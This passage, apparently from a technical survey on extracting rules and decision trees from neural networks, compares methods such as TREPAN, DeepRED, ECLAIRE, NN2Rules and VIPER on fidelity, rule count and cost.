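If x₁ and x₂ are two temperatures, the rule "the second is higher than the first" is much easier to understand than a tree with 50 leaves. Someone reading the tree might not notice that all its thresholds describe a single comparison. But a hyperplane rule for 20 inputs could have 20 weights, and if the inputs are ages, incomes and blood pressures, their weighted sum has no obvious meaning.

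A tree's total size also overstates the work of following a single prediction. In a balanced version of the 50-leaf tree, each case passes through only five or six tests, compared with three or four in the 10-leaf tree. Bologna and Hayashi cite Freitas's argument that a model with few rules isn't necessarily comprehensible. Freitas proposed a measure that depends strongly on the average number of conditions per rule, and by that measure the 50-leaf tree is less than twice as complex as the 10-leaf one. That measure suits someone who wants to explain one decision, but an auditor looking for mistakes anywhere in the model has to read all 50 leaves.

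The user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* also suggests that size is an incomplete guide to readability. Besides the diabetes questions, participants answered questions about a policy for balancing a pole, such as whether its action depended on the cart's position. They did at least as well with a 15-node tree as with a smaller set of rules, though the difference wasn't significant. Neither format used weighted sums, so the study didn't test how well people read hyperplane rules.

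### Fidelity as the rules grow

Craven plotted fidelity against tree size for TREPAN on six problems, using trees with up to 31 internal nodes. On NETtalk, the word-stress problem, fidelity kept rising as the trees grew. On the promoter and telephone problems, larger trees brought little improvement. Craven suggests decision trees don't suit some of these networks. The promoter networks, for example, gave significant weight to many of their 57 inputs, which only a fairly large decision tree can describe.

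The curves also show that the choice of inputs to query matters more than the number of queries. When Craven drew inputs evenly from the whole input space instead of imitating the training data, fidelity was considerably lower on the heart-disease, NETtalk and telephone problems. On the telephone problem, much of the resulting TREPAN tree covered regions where real cases hardly ever occur.

Ramon and colleagues varied tree depth from one to five on nine data sets, such as the Facebook pages that people had liked or the words in news posts. The models they explained were logistic regressions with thousands of inputs. They chose the limit of five tests per path, and so at most 32 rules, to keep the explanations simple. (For the diagonal boundary, 32 leaves would allow a fidelity of 98.4% at best.)

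Fidelity generally rose with tree depth, but on two data sets it barely changed. One task was to recognise news posts about atheism, which made up 4.2% of the total. A rule that never predicts "atheism" would agree with the model on about 96% of posts. The extracted tree reached 96.4%, but its F1 score for "atheism" was only 33%. When fidelity barely changes with depth, a small tree may be good enough, or the tree may be doing badly on a class too rare to affect overall fidelity much.

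Changing the inputs that rules test can raise fidelity more than adding rules. One model used 190,991 inputs to predict whether a Flickr photo would attract comments. Trees that tested these inputs directly had a fidelity of 63.2% and an F1 score below 1%, so they almost always gave the same answer. When Ramon and colleagues grouped related inputs into 30 "metafeatures" and built trees from those with the same depth limit, fidelity rose to 83.7% and the F1 score to 78%. Grouping raised fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, but the reader has to work out what each group represents.

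Extra queries can also make the rules more repeatable. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reports an experiment that extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model. With 2,000 samples per split, any two trees had the same test at an average of 52% of their nodes. With 20,000 samples, this rose to 67%. About a third of the tests still depended on which inputs the method happened to draw, so an auditor shouldn't read too much into a particular threshold in a single tree.

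### Why simpler rule sets can have higher fidelity

Bologna and Hayashi found that the models with the simplest rules tended to have the highest fidelity, which looks like the opposite of the staircase result. They extracted rules from 17 kinds of model, including ensembles of networks, support vector machines and sets of small decision trees, on 25 two-class data sets. This table shows the fidelity and rule accuracy, in percent, of two of the models on four of the data sets. The simple model combines 200 trees with one split each, and the complex one combines 200 trees with four splits each and uses a different training method.

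| Data set | Simple model: rules / fidelity / accuracy | Complex model: rules / fidelity / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 2.0 / 100.0 / 85.6 | 76.8 / 94.6 / 85.1 |
| German credit | 6.0 / 100.0 / 72.3 | 174.2 / 88.0 / 73.1 |
| Diabetes | 11.6 / 99.8 / 75.0 | 114.9 / 90.2 / 72.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 / 100.0 / 70.0 | 28.6 / 99.9 / 100.0 |

Unlike the staircase calculation, which grows the tree while keeping the network fixed, Bologna and Hayashi's comparison varies the model. Their extraction method adds rules until they match the model on every training example, so a more complicated model needs more rules. Those rules are also more likely to be wrong about new cases.

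Both results can hold, as in the unit square example. For a network that outputs "yes" when x₁ > 0.5, a tree with two leaves has perfect fidelity. The diagonal network needs a tree with 50 leaves to reach 99%. The smaller tree is more faithful across these two networks, but cutting the 50-leaf tree to two leaves would lower its fidelity to 75%.

The errors in Bologna and Hayashi's experiments arise because a limited number of training examples doesn't show where every part of the decision boundary lies. The form of the rules can't explain the errors, because Bologna and Hayashi converted every model into a network that rounds each input to one of a limited number of levels. This makes the boundaries run parallel to the axes, so if-then rules could follow them exactly. Their method reads the network's internals, so the same trend might not hold for TREPAN or RxREN.

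The tic-tac-toe row shows the risk of choosing a model for the fidelity of its rules. Two rules described the simple model perfectly but were correct only 70% of the time. The complex model needed about 29 rules, which were almost always correct.

### When speed still matters

Query time no longer matters for most networks in this literature. Craven's largest models, the telephone ensembles, had nearly 11,000 weights and biases each. Even 625,000 queries to one of them take about 7 billion multiplications, or several seconds at a billion multiplications per second.

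Suppose instead that the model belongs to someone else, whose service answers one query per second and charges a tenth of a cent for each. TREPAN's 12,000 queries would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost $12. With the thesis settings, extraction would take a week and cost $625, and a full truth table would take 12 days and cost about $1,050.

If the service accepts large batches but returns answers slowly, the number of rounds matters more than the number of queries. An auditor could submit a whole truth table in one round. RxREN would need 11 rounds under the assumptions above, because each attempt to remove an input depends on the result of the last. TREPAN would need up to 15 if each split required a new round. Growing the tree one level at a time would reduce the number to about four, and Craven found that growing it this way hardly affected fidelity.

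Search time matters when someone has to extract rules repeatedly. Bologna and Hayashi trained models and extracted rules 42,500 times for their comparison, so even one second per run would have added up to almost 12 hours. They also describe a doctor whose patient isn't covered by any rule. The doctor could extract the rules again with that patient included, but would have to wait and might get a very different set of rules.

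An auditor who can make only a few queries should probably start by relabelling real inputs, which takes one query per input and gave most of the gain in Dancey's experiments. It also helps to keep some queries to check the fidelity of the extracted rules. If fidelity is about 95%, measuring it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 realistic inputs that were not used in the extraction. These inputs don't need true labels.

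## Do methods that read the weights achieve higher fidelity?

Someone who has a network's weights can read rules from its units instead of inferring them from queries. This can raise fidelity to 100%, but so far only for small networks, and the rules are often too numerous or complicated to read easily. When a method reads the units but only approximates what each one does, its fidelity is often close to that of an ordinary tree trained on the network's answers, and sometimes far lower.

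The argument for reading the units is that a network splits a problem into parts, which a sample of inputs and outputs doesn't show. Zilke describes decompositional extraction as a way to divide and conquer, since each hidden unit may compute something simple even when the whole network doesn't. *NN2Rules* repeats the common view that decompositional methods have higher fidelity and pedagogical ones give more readable rules.

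Decompositional methods can lose fidelity in deeper networks, because they usually have to describe every layer and their errors can build up. If the rules for each of five layers were right 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, all five would be right for only about 90% of inputs. A pedagogical method avoids this build-up because it does the same work whether the network has two layers or twenty.

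### How DeepRED works back through the layers

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, published the main results of Zilke's thesis of 2015. They knew of no earlier method that anyone had tested on networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED extends CRED, a method by Sato and Tsukimoto for networks with one hidden layer, and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the output of every hidden unit.
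2. Use C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts the network's class from the last hidden layer. One of its rules might be "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1".
3. Treat each condition, such as h₂ > 0.5, as a new yes-or-no question, and grow a tree that answers it from the layer before.
4. Repeat this until every condition refers to the network's inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into one another, one layer at a time, and delete contradictions and redundant conditions.

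The last step, substitution, causes most of the trouble because it can multiply the number of rules at each layer. If a rule has three conditions, and ten rules describe each condition in terms of the previous layer, substitution can turn that one rule into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules.

### DeepRED against a relabelled tree

Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks, two of them trained on artificial data that follow known rules. The digit and letter problems each had two classes. Each run could use up to 10,000 megabytes of memory and take up to 24 hours.

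| Problem | Layer sizes | Training examples | Runs completed | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial I | 5-10-5-2 | 20,000 | 11 of 36 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial II | 5-10-5-2 | 3,348 | 23 of 36 | 13 | 0 |
| Letters | 16-40-30-26 | 1,239 | 26 of 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 784-10-5-2 | 12,056 | 4 of 21 | 7 | 10 |
| Eight-bit parity | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 150 | 12 of 12 | 0 | 0 |

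Nearly half of the runs failed. All the memory failures happened during substitution, and the time failures came from large training sets. The networks are small, and the digit network has only 15 hidden units.

The pedagogical baseline was C4.5, trained on the same examples with the network's answers as labels and without further queries to the network. On the digits, it reached a fidelity of about 94% with eight conditions in total. DeepRED also reached 94%, but used 120,426 conditions. DeepRED's smallest rule set had a single condition and a fidelity of 87%. In one run DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules, and the computer couldn't finish measuring their fidelity in the time allowed.

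The baseline also did much better on the second artificial problem, which Zilke designed to be easy for a decision tree. On the first, DeepRED produced four rules with 12 conditions and a fidelity of about 93%, while one baseline result had 35 rules with 265 conditions and a fidelity of about 92%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the baseline, C4.5. Before some of the DeepRED runs, Zilke used RxREN's pruning method to remove inputs. DeepRED's four-rule result used three of the five inputs, while the baseline always had all five. A tree with fewer than ten leaves can express those four rules, so C4.5 might have found them too with the same three inputs, but Zilke didn't test this. RxREN's pruning treats the network as a black box, so part of DeepRED's advantage may not have come from reading the units.

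Pruning also explains most of the missing fidelity, because it removed two inputs, x₄ and x₅, that one of the rules behind the data depends on. That rule applies when x₃ > x₄ > x₅ and x₂ > 0. I calculate from the published rules that it decides the answer in about 7% of cases.

Otherwise, pruning helped mainly by making extraction possible. In 8 of the 13 groups of runs that differed only in pruning, DeepRED finished only when Zilke removed inputs first. Pruning usually shortened the rules and caused no clear downward trend in fidelity, although on the digits fidelity fell sharply when the allowed loss of accuracy rose from 5% to 10%. Fidelity improved when DeepRED received 25% of the training examples instead of 10%, but with more than 25% it often fell on the letters and the second artificial problem.

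### Why a tree can't learn parity from samples

DeepRED did best on eight-bit parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of eight bits are 1. Its rules matched the network on every test case, and the baseline never did better than 50%.

A greedy tree learner picks the test that best separates the classes, but here no test on a single bit separates them. Of the 128 cases in which the first bit is 1, 64 are odd and 64 are even, and the same is true when it is 0. The other bits split the cases the same way, so every bit has an information gain of zero. Even knowing seven of the bits doesn't help, because the eighth can still change the answer. The learner therefore has to choose its tests based on chance imbalances in the sample.

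The resulting tree does worse than guessing on new cases. Any leaf reached without testing every bit covers equal numbers of odd and even cases. If most of the training cases in that leaf are odd, most of the remaining cases must be even, but the tree labels them all "odd". Because the training and test sets together contained all 256 cases, fidelity on the test set couldn't exceed 50%.

DeepRED avoids this because the network solves the problem in small steps. Its first hidden layer detects whether two bits are both 1 or both 0, and the next layer combines these results to show whether the bits differ. Later layers compare the results in the same way. C4.5 can learn each of these steps, and the training data need only include the relevant combinations for each pair. For four bits, the cases 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough. For eight bits, DeepRED recovered the full function from 150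 of the 256 cases, though writing it out took 128 rules with eight conditions each.

The test has two limitations. Zilke built the parity network by hand, because training one is difficult, and gave each unit a single function. The units in a trained network may not have such distinct functions. The baseline also could query the network only on the training inputs. A method without that restriction could submit all 256 possible inputs and get the complete table of outputs.

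However, queries wouldn't make a greedy search succeed on a larger parity problem. An m-of-n test that leaves out even one bit also has zero gain, so TREPAN would have little to guide its choice of tests. An exact tree with one bit per test needs 255 tests for eight bits, and the number roughly doubles with each added bit.

### Fewer approximations with ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ECLAIRE to avoid the very large number of rules that DeepRED generates. ECLAIRE takes each hidden layer separately and learns rules that predict the network's class from that layer's outputs. For each of these rules, it then labels every training input by whether all the rule's conditions hold, and learns new rules that predict this label directly from the inputs. The final rule set combines the new rules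 from all layers and classifies by majority vote.

Because ECLAIRE replaces a whole rule at once, it doesn't have to multiply out the descriptions of separate conditions. It makes only two approximations per layer. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while DeepRED's can grow exponentially.

The experiments gave the same networks to ECLAIRE, a version of DeepRED, and a C5.0 rule learner trained on the networks' answers. C5.0 is the successor to C4.5. Each cell shows fidelity in percent and the average number of rules:

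| Problem | Relabelled C5.0 | DeepRED version | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with eight irrelevant inputs | 53.0 / 1 | 88.1 / 9,150 | 91.4 / 87 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0 / 22 | 92.3 / 4,141 | 94.7 / 48 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3 / 13 | 89.3 / 599 | 89.4 / 30 |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 85.4 / 58 | 81.0 / 5,143 | 87.4 / 396 |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.1 / 151 | 86.4 / 263 | 94.6 / 1,485 |
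| Letters, 26 classes | 60.3 / 468 | 4.1 / 16,203 | 55.7 / 1,219 |

The exclusive-or row confirms the parity result on a trained network. Relabelled C5.0 gave every input the same answer, while both methods that read the hidden layers recovered most of the function.

On the other five problems, the DeepRED version never beat the relabelled learner. On the letters problem, which has 26 classes, its fidelity was about the same as random guessing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to prune its intermediate rules heavily on the larger problems because most other settings ran for more than six hours.

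ECLAIRE did better than the relabelled learner on four of those five problems, but only by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, and with two to ten times as many rules. It was also slower, taking 49 minutes on MiniBooNE compared with 87 seconds for C5.0. On the letters problem, ECLAIRE scored 4.6 points lower than the relabelled learner, but a variant that also learned rules directly from the inputs scored higher than the relabelled learner, at 64.7%. That variant combines a black-box method with the hidden layers, which suggests that each can capture something the other misses.

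The table supports the paper's main conclusion that ECLAIRE improves on earlier decompositional methods. It gives much weaker support to the idea that reading the layers works better than treating the network as a black box, except where inputs interact as they do in exclusive-or.

### Exact rules for small networks

Unlike DeepRED and ECLAIRE, which approximate what the hidden units do, *NN2Rules* computes it exactly, so its full rule list matches the network on every possible input (100% fidelity). It applies to networks with categorical inputs and ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. For each unit, it lists the combinations of categories that switch the unit on or off and the resulting weighted sum. It then combines these lists layer by layer.

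The experiments used networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The full lists can be long, so *NN2Rules* also reports a shortened list, which keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The comparison is with the simplified "TREPAN", a tree trained on relabelled training inputs. Fidelity is in percent, first on all test cases and then on those the network gets wrong:

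| Data set | Rules, full list | Rules, shortened list | Shortened list: all / errors | Relabelled tree: all / errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2 / 98.2 | 94.9 / 85.5 |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9 / 93.3 | 93.6 / 90.4 |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5 / 53.1 | 98.4 / 87.5 |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5 / 53.8 | 95.1 / 38.5 |

The relabelled tree describes the network less well where the network is wrong. This is to be expected, because a learner that has only the training inputs has little information about how the network treats unusual new cases. But shortening the rule list also lowers its fidelity on the network's errors. On the nursery data, dropping 38 of the 280 rules cut that fidelity from 100% to 53.1%, well below the tree's score. Some of these scores depend on very few cases. The car figures are consistent with a total of 13 network errors,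 of which the tree repeated five.

Leaving out the inputs TREPAN generates matters most for this part of the test, because some of them might resemble the cases the network gets wrong. An auditor with a list of those errors could also query the network on similar cases.

Exact fidelity was also possible here without the weights. The income data, the largest of the four datasets, have only 108,864 possible combinations of categories. Someone with black-box access could submit every combination to the network, using fewer queries than TREPAN needs with the thesis settings.

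#### Turning a ReLU network into a tree

With continuous inputs, a method that reads the weights can build a tree that reproduces a ReLU network exactly, which queries can't do. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the tree can test the units one at a time and then compute that sum.

Suppose a network has two hidden units that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and outputs "yes" when they add up to more than 0.5. The first unit is on when x₁ > x₂, and the second when x₂ > x₁. That gives four on-off patterns, but both units can't be on at once. The remaining three patterns give two rules for "yes":

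- If x₁ > x₂ and x₁ − x₂ > 0.5, then "yes".
- If x₂ > x₁ and x₂ − x₁ > 0.5, then "yes".

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, but notes that finding and storing all the regions is difficult. According to *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), a network with n units gives a tree of depth n. That tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this correspondence in reverse, training a network of M units to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

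Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, tested an exact conversion called EC-DT on 20 problems. Their networks had two hidden layers of five units, which allow 1,024 on-off patterns. Most of these are contradictory, and on 18 of the problems the average number of rules left was between 10 and 110. These are the results for five problems, with C5 as the pedagogical baseline:

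| Problem | C5 fidelity (%) | C5 rules | C5 conditions per rule | EC-DT rules | EC-DT conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 99.95 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Points inside or outside a circle | 97.5 | 38.7 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 11 |
| Skin colour | 91.9 | 48.3 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 11 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 84.9 | 86.4 | 6.7 | 109.9 | 11 |
| Balance scale | 84.6 | 19.0 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 10 |

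EC-DT had 100% fidelity on all 20 problems, while C5 averaged 95.3%. The gap was largest where classes overlapped or had slanted boundaries. On the room occupancy problem, two or three short rules were almost perfect, so an exact description added very little.

The EC-DT rules are much harder to read than you would expect from their number. One C5 rule for skin colour tests whether a pixel's blue value is above 92, its green value at most 157 and its red value above 231. The corresponding EC-DT example has 11 inequalities, each with a separate weight for each of the three colours. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the rules as regions on a colour map, which works well with three inputs but would be difficult with thirty.

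They also tested a compromise, Extended C-Net, which learns a C5 tree from the last hidden layer and translates the tree's conditions into weighted sums of the inputs. Its average fidelity was 96.9%, and it usually needed fewer rules than C5, though C5 had higher fidelity on five of the 20 problems.

Exact conversion scales very poorly with network size. The MiniBooNE network in the ECLAIRE experiments has 248 hidden units, so the number of possible on-off patterns has 75 digits. Most of these patterns can't occur, but a program still has to find the ones that can.

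Another option is to design a network so that its rules are easy to read off. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) takes this approach and argues that extraction after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". This is true of approximate methods, but EC-DT and *NN2Rules* both extract rules after training without a gap. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain an existing network to make extraction easier (*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*). As with RE-Re-RX, the rules then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

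### How far the figures can be compared

Results from different papers are hard to combine, even when the data set has the same name. On letter recognition, TREPAN had a fidelity of 14.8% in Vilone and Longo's tests, while relabelled C5.0 reached 60.3% in tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The networks, settings and data splits were different, so these figures don't show how the two methods compare. Zilke's letter problem had only two classes, so its scores can't be compared with either figure.

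Missing software has made this worse. Zilke looked for existing programs and contacted researchers who had developed promising methods, but found only one working implementation, TREPAN's, written in C. Zilke decided not to use it, reasoning that extending it to deep networks would take about as much effort as implementing another method. This reason is surprising, because TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, and the published paper itself notes that most pedagogical methods should work on deep networks without major changes. As a result, the most detailed early test of a decompositional method on deep networks used plain C4.5 as the comparison.

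A few years later, DeepRED also had no up-to-date implementation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced its C4.5 with C5.0 and say their version outperforms the original. They also tried a range of settings for each method and reported the best result, which tends to inflate the results for every method. Their code is public, as is the code for *NN2Rules* and EC-DT, so later comparisons should be easier to repeat.

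Recent work hasn't settled the question. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) claims that decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks, and *Bern2Edge* (2026) still cites TREPAN, DeepRED and ECLAIRE as the standard earlier methods. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) directly compares four extraction methods on five network designs and finds that its own rules are the most accurate.

But accuracy doesn't determine fidelity. In the best case, the network was right 96.3% of the time and the rules 94%, so their fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%. The paper also compares its 94% with a published accuracy of 91.8% for ECLAIRE, but the two scores evidently come from different tasks. The 91.8% matches ECLAIRE's score on the exclusive-or problem, where an ordinary tree scored only 52.6%, while an ordinary tree reached 84.4% on the data for *xDNN(ASP)*. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*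 (2025) notes that "fidelity" in the literature often refers to agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

The tests described here all compare methods that read the weights with pedagogical baselines that learn only from relabelled training data and make no extra queries to the network. The most useful missing experiment would compare ECLAIRE with TREPAN on the same networks, with TREPAN's queries switched on.

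## Do these methods work on images, text and control policies?

A black-box method can query any classifier, however deep, because depth only affects how long each query takes. Images and text are difficult because each input consists of thousands of pixels or words, and a rule about a single pixel or word explains very little. Most methods that address this problem use rules about larger features, such as groups of related words or weighted patterns of pixels.

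### Why single pixels and words make poor rules

In 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, the condition "the middle pixel is bright" holds for many 1s, 3s and 8s. Moving a digit a few pixels sideways can make the condition false without changing which digit it is.

Text and behavioural data pose a different problem because almost every value is zero. Ramon and colleagues cite a study of Facebook users who had liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages, or 0.3%. If a decision tree has at most five tests on any path, each checking whether a user likes a page of average popularity, at least 98.5% of users will like none of the pages on the all-"no" path and so get the same answer. Popular pages divide users more evenly, but their meaning can be obscure. In that study, liking the page "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

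Sampling also gets harder. If TREPAN drew each pixel independently, it would produce random specks instead of digits. If two related pages each have 0.3% of users as fans, independent draws would make only about one invented user in 100,000 a fan of both, though real fans of one often like the other. Unlabeled real images or texts make better queries and are often plentiful.

Learning a decision tree from queries alone is also computationally hard, according to *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024). The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for extracting trees, but the algorithm uses the network's internal structure and assumes that the network's hidden representation encodes each path of the tree in a simple linear form.

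### Grouping words and likes into metafeatures

The metafeatures that Ramon and colleagues used to raise fidelity on eight of nine data sets are groups of related inputs. For Facebook likes, the method works as follows:

1. Put the data in a table X with one row per person and one column per page. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates X by a product LR, where neither L nor R contains negative numbers and R has one row per group.
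2. Assign each page to the group that has the largest weight for it in R.
3. For each person, calculate the share of their likes that falls in each group.
4. Grow a CART tree that predicts the model's answers from these shares.

If someone likes ten pages and four of them are in a group about machine learning, their value for that group is 0.4. A test such as "at least 20% of likes are in this group" is a hyperplane rule over all the pages. Each liked page inside the group adds 0.8, each liked page outside it subtracts 0.2, and the test holds if the total is zero or more.

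The average gain in fidelity was 6 percentage points, but two data sets account for most of it. Fidelity rose by 20.5 points on the Flickr photos, by 17.3 on a dating site, and by an average of 2.4 on the other seven. The dating-site results also contain an error. One set of rules is reported to be 99.6% accurate, but the model's accuracy was 82.7% and the rules agreed with it 93.1% of the time, so their accuracy can't have exceeded 89.6%.

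Hand-made groups are easier to understand than automatic ones but less faithful. On the Facebook data, 50 hand-made groups raised fidelity from 75.1% to 77.7%, while 70 automatic groups raised it to 81.7%. On one set of film-viewing data, hand-made groups lowered fidelity from 75.5% to 71.5%, while automatic groups raised it to 78.9%.

Using too few groups puts unrelated pages together, while using too many makes the groups nearly as sparse as the pages. The extracted rules also tended to be less repeatable with more groups. Ramon and colleagues assume that readers can make sense of the automatic groups, but they didn't test this. The method needs only class labels, so it would work the same way on a neural network as on their logistic regressions, though the gains might differ.

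### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, avoid single pixels by letting every node look at the whole image. Each node i has a weight for every pixel, which together make up its filter wᵢ, and a bias bᵢ. It sends image x to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

where a larger β makes the choice more decisive. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Gradient descent adjusts all the nodes together, whereas TREPAN and CART choose one test at a time. A penalty encourages each node to use both its branches, because otherwise some nodes sent almost everything the same way.

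The tree learns partly from the network's probabilities, so the network must output these and not just labels. If the network gives an image a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 30% chance of being an 8, the tree also learns that this 3 looks somewhat like an 8. For the digits, Frosst and Hinton mixed these probabilities with the true labels. This mix is better suited to a tree meant to replace the network than to one meant to audit it.

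They report accuracy but not fidelity. The accuracies still limit how often the tree and the network can agree, which gives the last column of this table (all figures are percentages):

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree trained without the network | Tree trained with the network | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 96.0 to 97.6 |
| Letters | 95.9 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 76.9 to 85.1 |
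| Connect 4 | not reported | 78.6 | 80.6 | – |

Learning from the network closed about half the gap between the tree and the network on the digits, but only a sixth of it on the letters.

The digit tree has eight levels of tests and up to 255 filters. Each classification uses eight of these filters, which together contain 6,272 pixel weights. That is too many to interpret as numbers, but each filter can be displayed as a picture. In a smaller tree, one filter that separates 3s from 8s responds to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The first filter for Connect 4 separates games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre. The letter data consist of separate measurements, so their filters don't form pictures.

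### Thousands of pixel rules

Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, extracted thousands of ordinary if-then rules about single pixels from convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. Before training, they added a fixed layer after the input that rounded each pixel's brightness, much as Bologna and Hayashi's converted models rounded their inputs. This let them calculate every threshold that could affect the network's output. An image of 64 by 64 pixels with 255 brightness steps has about a million such thresholds.

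The first algorithm, Fidex, builds a rule for one image. It keeps adding the condition that most increases the rule's fidelity on the training images the rule covers, until fidelity reaches 100% or the search reaches its limit of 20 steps. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training image and ranks the rules by how many images they cover. It then keeps rules from the top of the list until they cover every training image. To save time, Fidex ignores 80% to 95% of the pixels, chosen at random, and a similar share of the thresholds at each step.

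| Task | Network accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 99.4 | 96.4 | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| Happy or unhappy faces | 90.8 | 93.1 | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.9 | 99.3 | 1,104 | 14.2 |

The face result is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "unhappy" would match the network on roughly three quarters of the test faces. Bologna and colleagues also don't report how well an ordinary decision tree performs when trained on the same networks' outputs.

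These scores depend partly on the network's own predictions. When an image satisfies rules for several classes, the method keeps only the rules for the class the network predicted. Such cases presumably count as agreement, although the rules alone couldn't determine which class to pick.

Individual rules can be informative. One rule for the digit 1 covered 242 test images and was correct for all of them. Many of the crack rules test for a dark spot near the centre of a bright image. But few people would read 6,000 rules, and one extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

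FidexGlo is eclectic rather than strictly black-box, because it calculates its thresholds from the first layer's weights but its rules link pixels directly to classes. It also requires the network to have the rounding layer, so an auditor would have to alter someone else's finished network by adding that layer before using FidexGlo. The search needs only class labels, so a black-box version could take its thresholds from the training data, as TREPAN does. Those thresholds wouldn't exactly match the network's boundaries.

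### Adding domain knowledge to TREPAN

Another way to make rules more meaningful is to favour inputs that people find familiar. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, did this with Trepan Reloaded. It uses an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field that records which are special cases of others. They expected general concepts to be easier to understand than specific ones, so they gave each feature an information content

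IC = 1 − log(concepts at or below this one) / log(all concepts in the ontology)

and multiplied its information gain by 1 − IC. In their example of 13 concepts, "entity" has 12 at or below it and keeps 97% of its gain. "Loan applicant" has two, counting the empty concept, and keeps 27%. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero.

In an online study, 63 people used trees from both versions of TREPAN, for either loans or heart disease. They classified cases, judged statements about the trees, and looked for actions that would change a decision:

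| Task | TREPAN: correct / average time | Trepan Reloaded: correct / average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% / 43 s | 94% / 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% / 28 s | 90% / 21 s |
| Find an action that changes the decision | 49% / 117 s | 67% / 58 s |

Fidelity fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 88.2% for heart disease and from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans. The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 had a PhD, so they weren't typical users. Because the study graded answers against the tree, it shows that people could read these trees more easily but doesn't show whether they understood the network better.

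The loan ontology left out credit history and education, so an auditor can't tell from the tree whether the network uses them. The small loan tree tests gender first partly because gender is a general concept in the ontology, so an auditor can't take that position as evidence that the network relies on gender most.

Confalonieri and colleagues tested their method only on tabular data. For images, they suggest linking named concepts to the features that a convolutional network has learned, but that would require looking inside the network.

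### Trees that imitate control policies

In each situation, or state, a control policy chooses an action, such as pushing a cart left or right to balance a pole. Its actions affect which states come next, which creates a sampling problem that patient records don't have. If a tree learns only from states the network visits, one small mistake can take it to a state the network would have avoided. The tree has no examples from that state, so it may make a worse mistake.

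Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, handle this with VIPER, which queries the network in the states that the tree itself reaches:

1. Run the network in the environment and record the states it visits and its actions.
2. Grow a CART tree from these examples, drawing the states where a wrong action costs most more often.
3. Run the tree, and query the network for the action it would take in each state the tree visits.
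4. Add these examples to the earlier ones and grow a new tree. Repeat, and return the best tree.

The weight of a state s in the second step is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes over after action a. If the worst action would lose 1 point in one state and 100 in another, VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often. It therefore needs the network's reward estimates, or at least its action probabilities, as well as an environment in which to run the tree.

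The weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score at the video game Pong, while the tree from DAGGER, the unweighted method VIPER builds on, needed 7,967. A tree with a single test could balance a pole. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. In Pong, the network played from images, but the tree received a few numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle.

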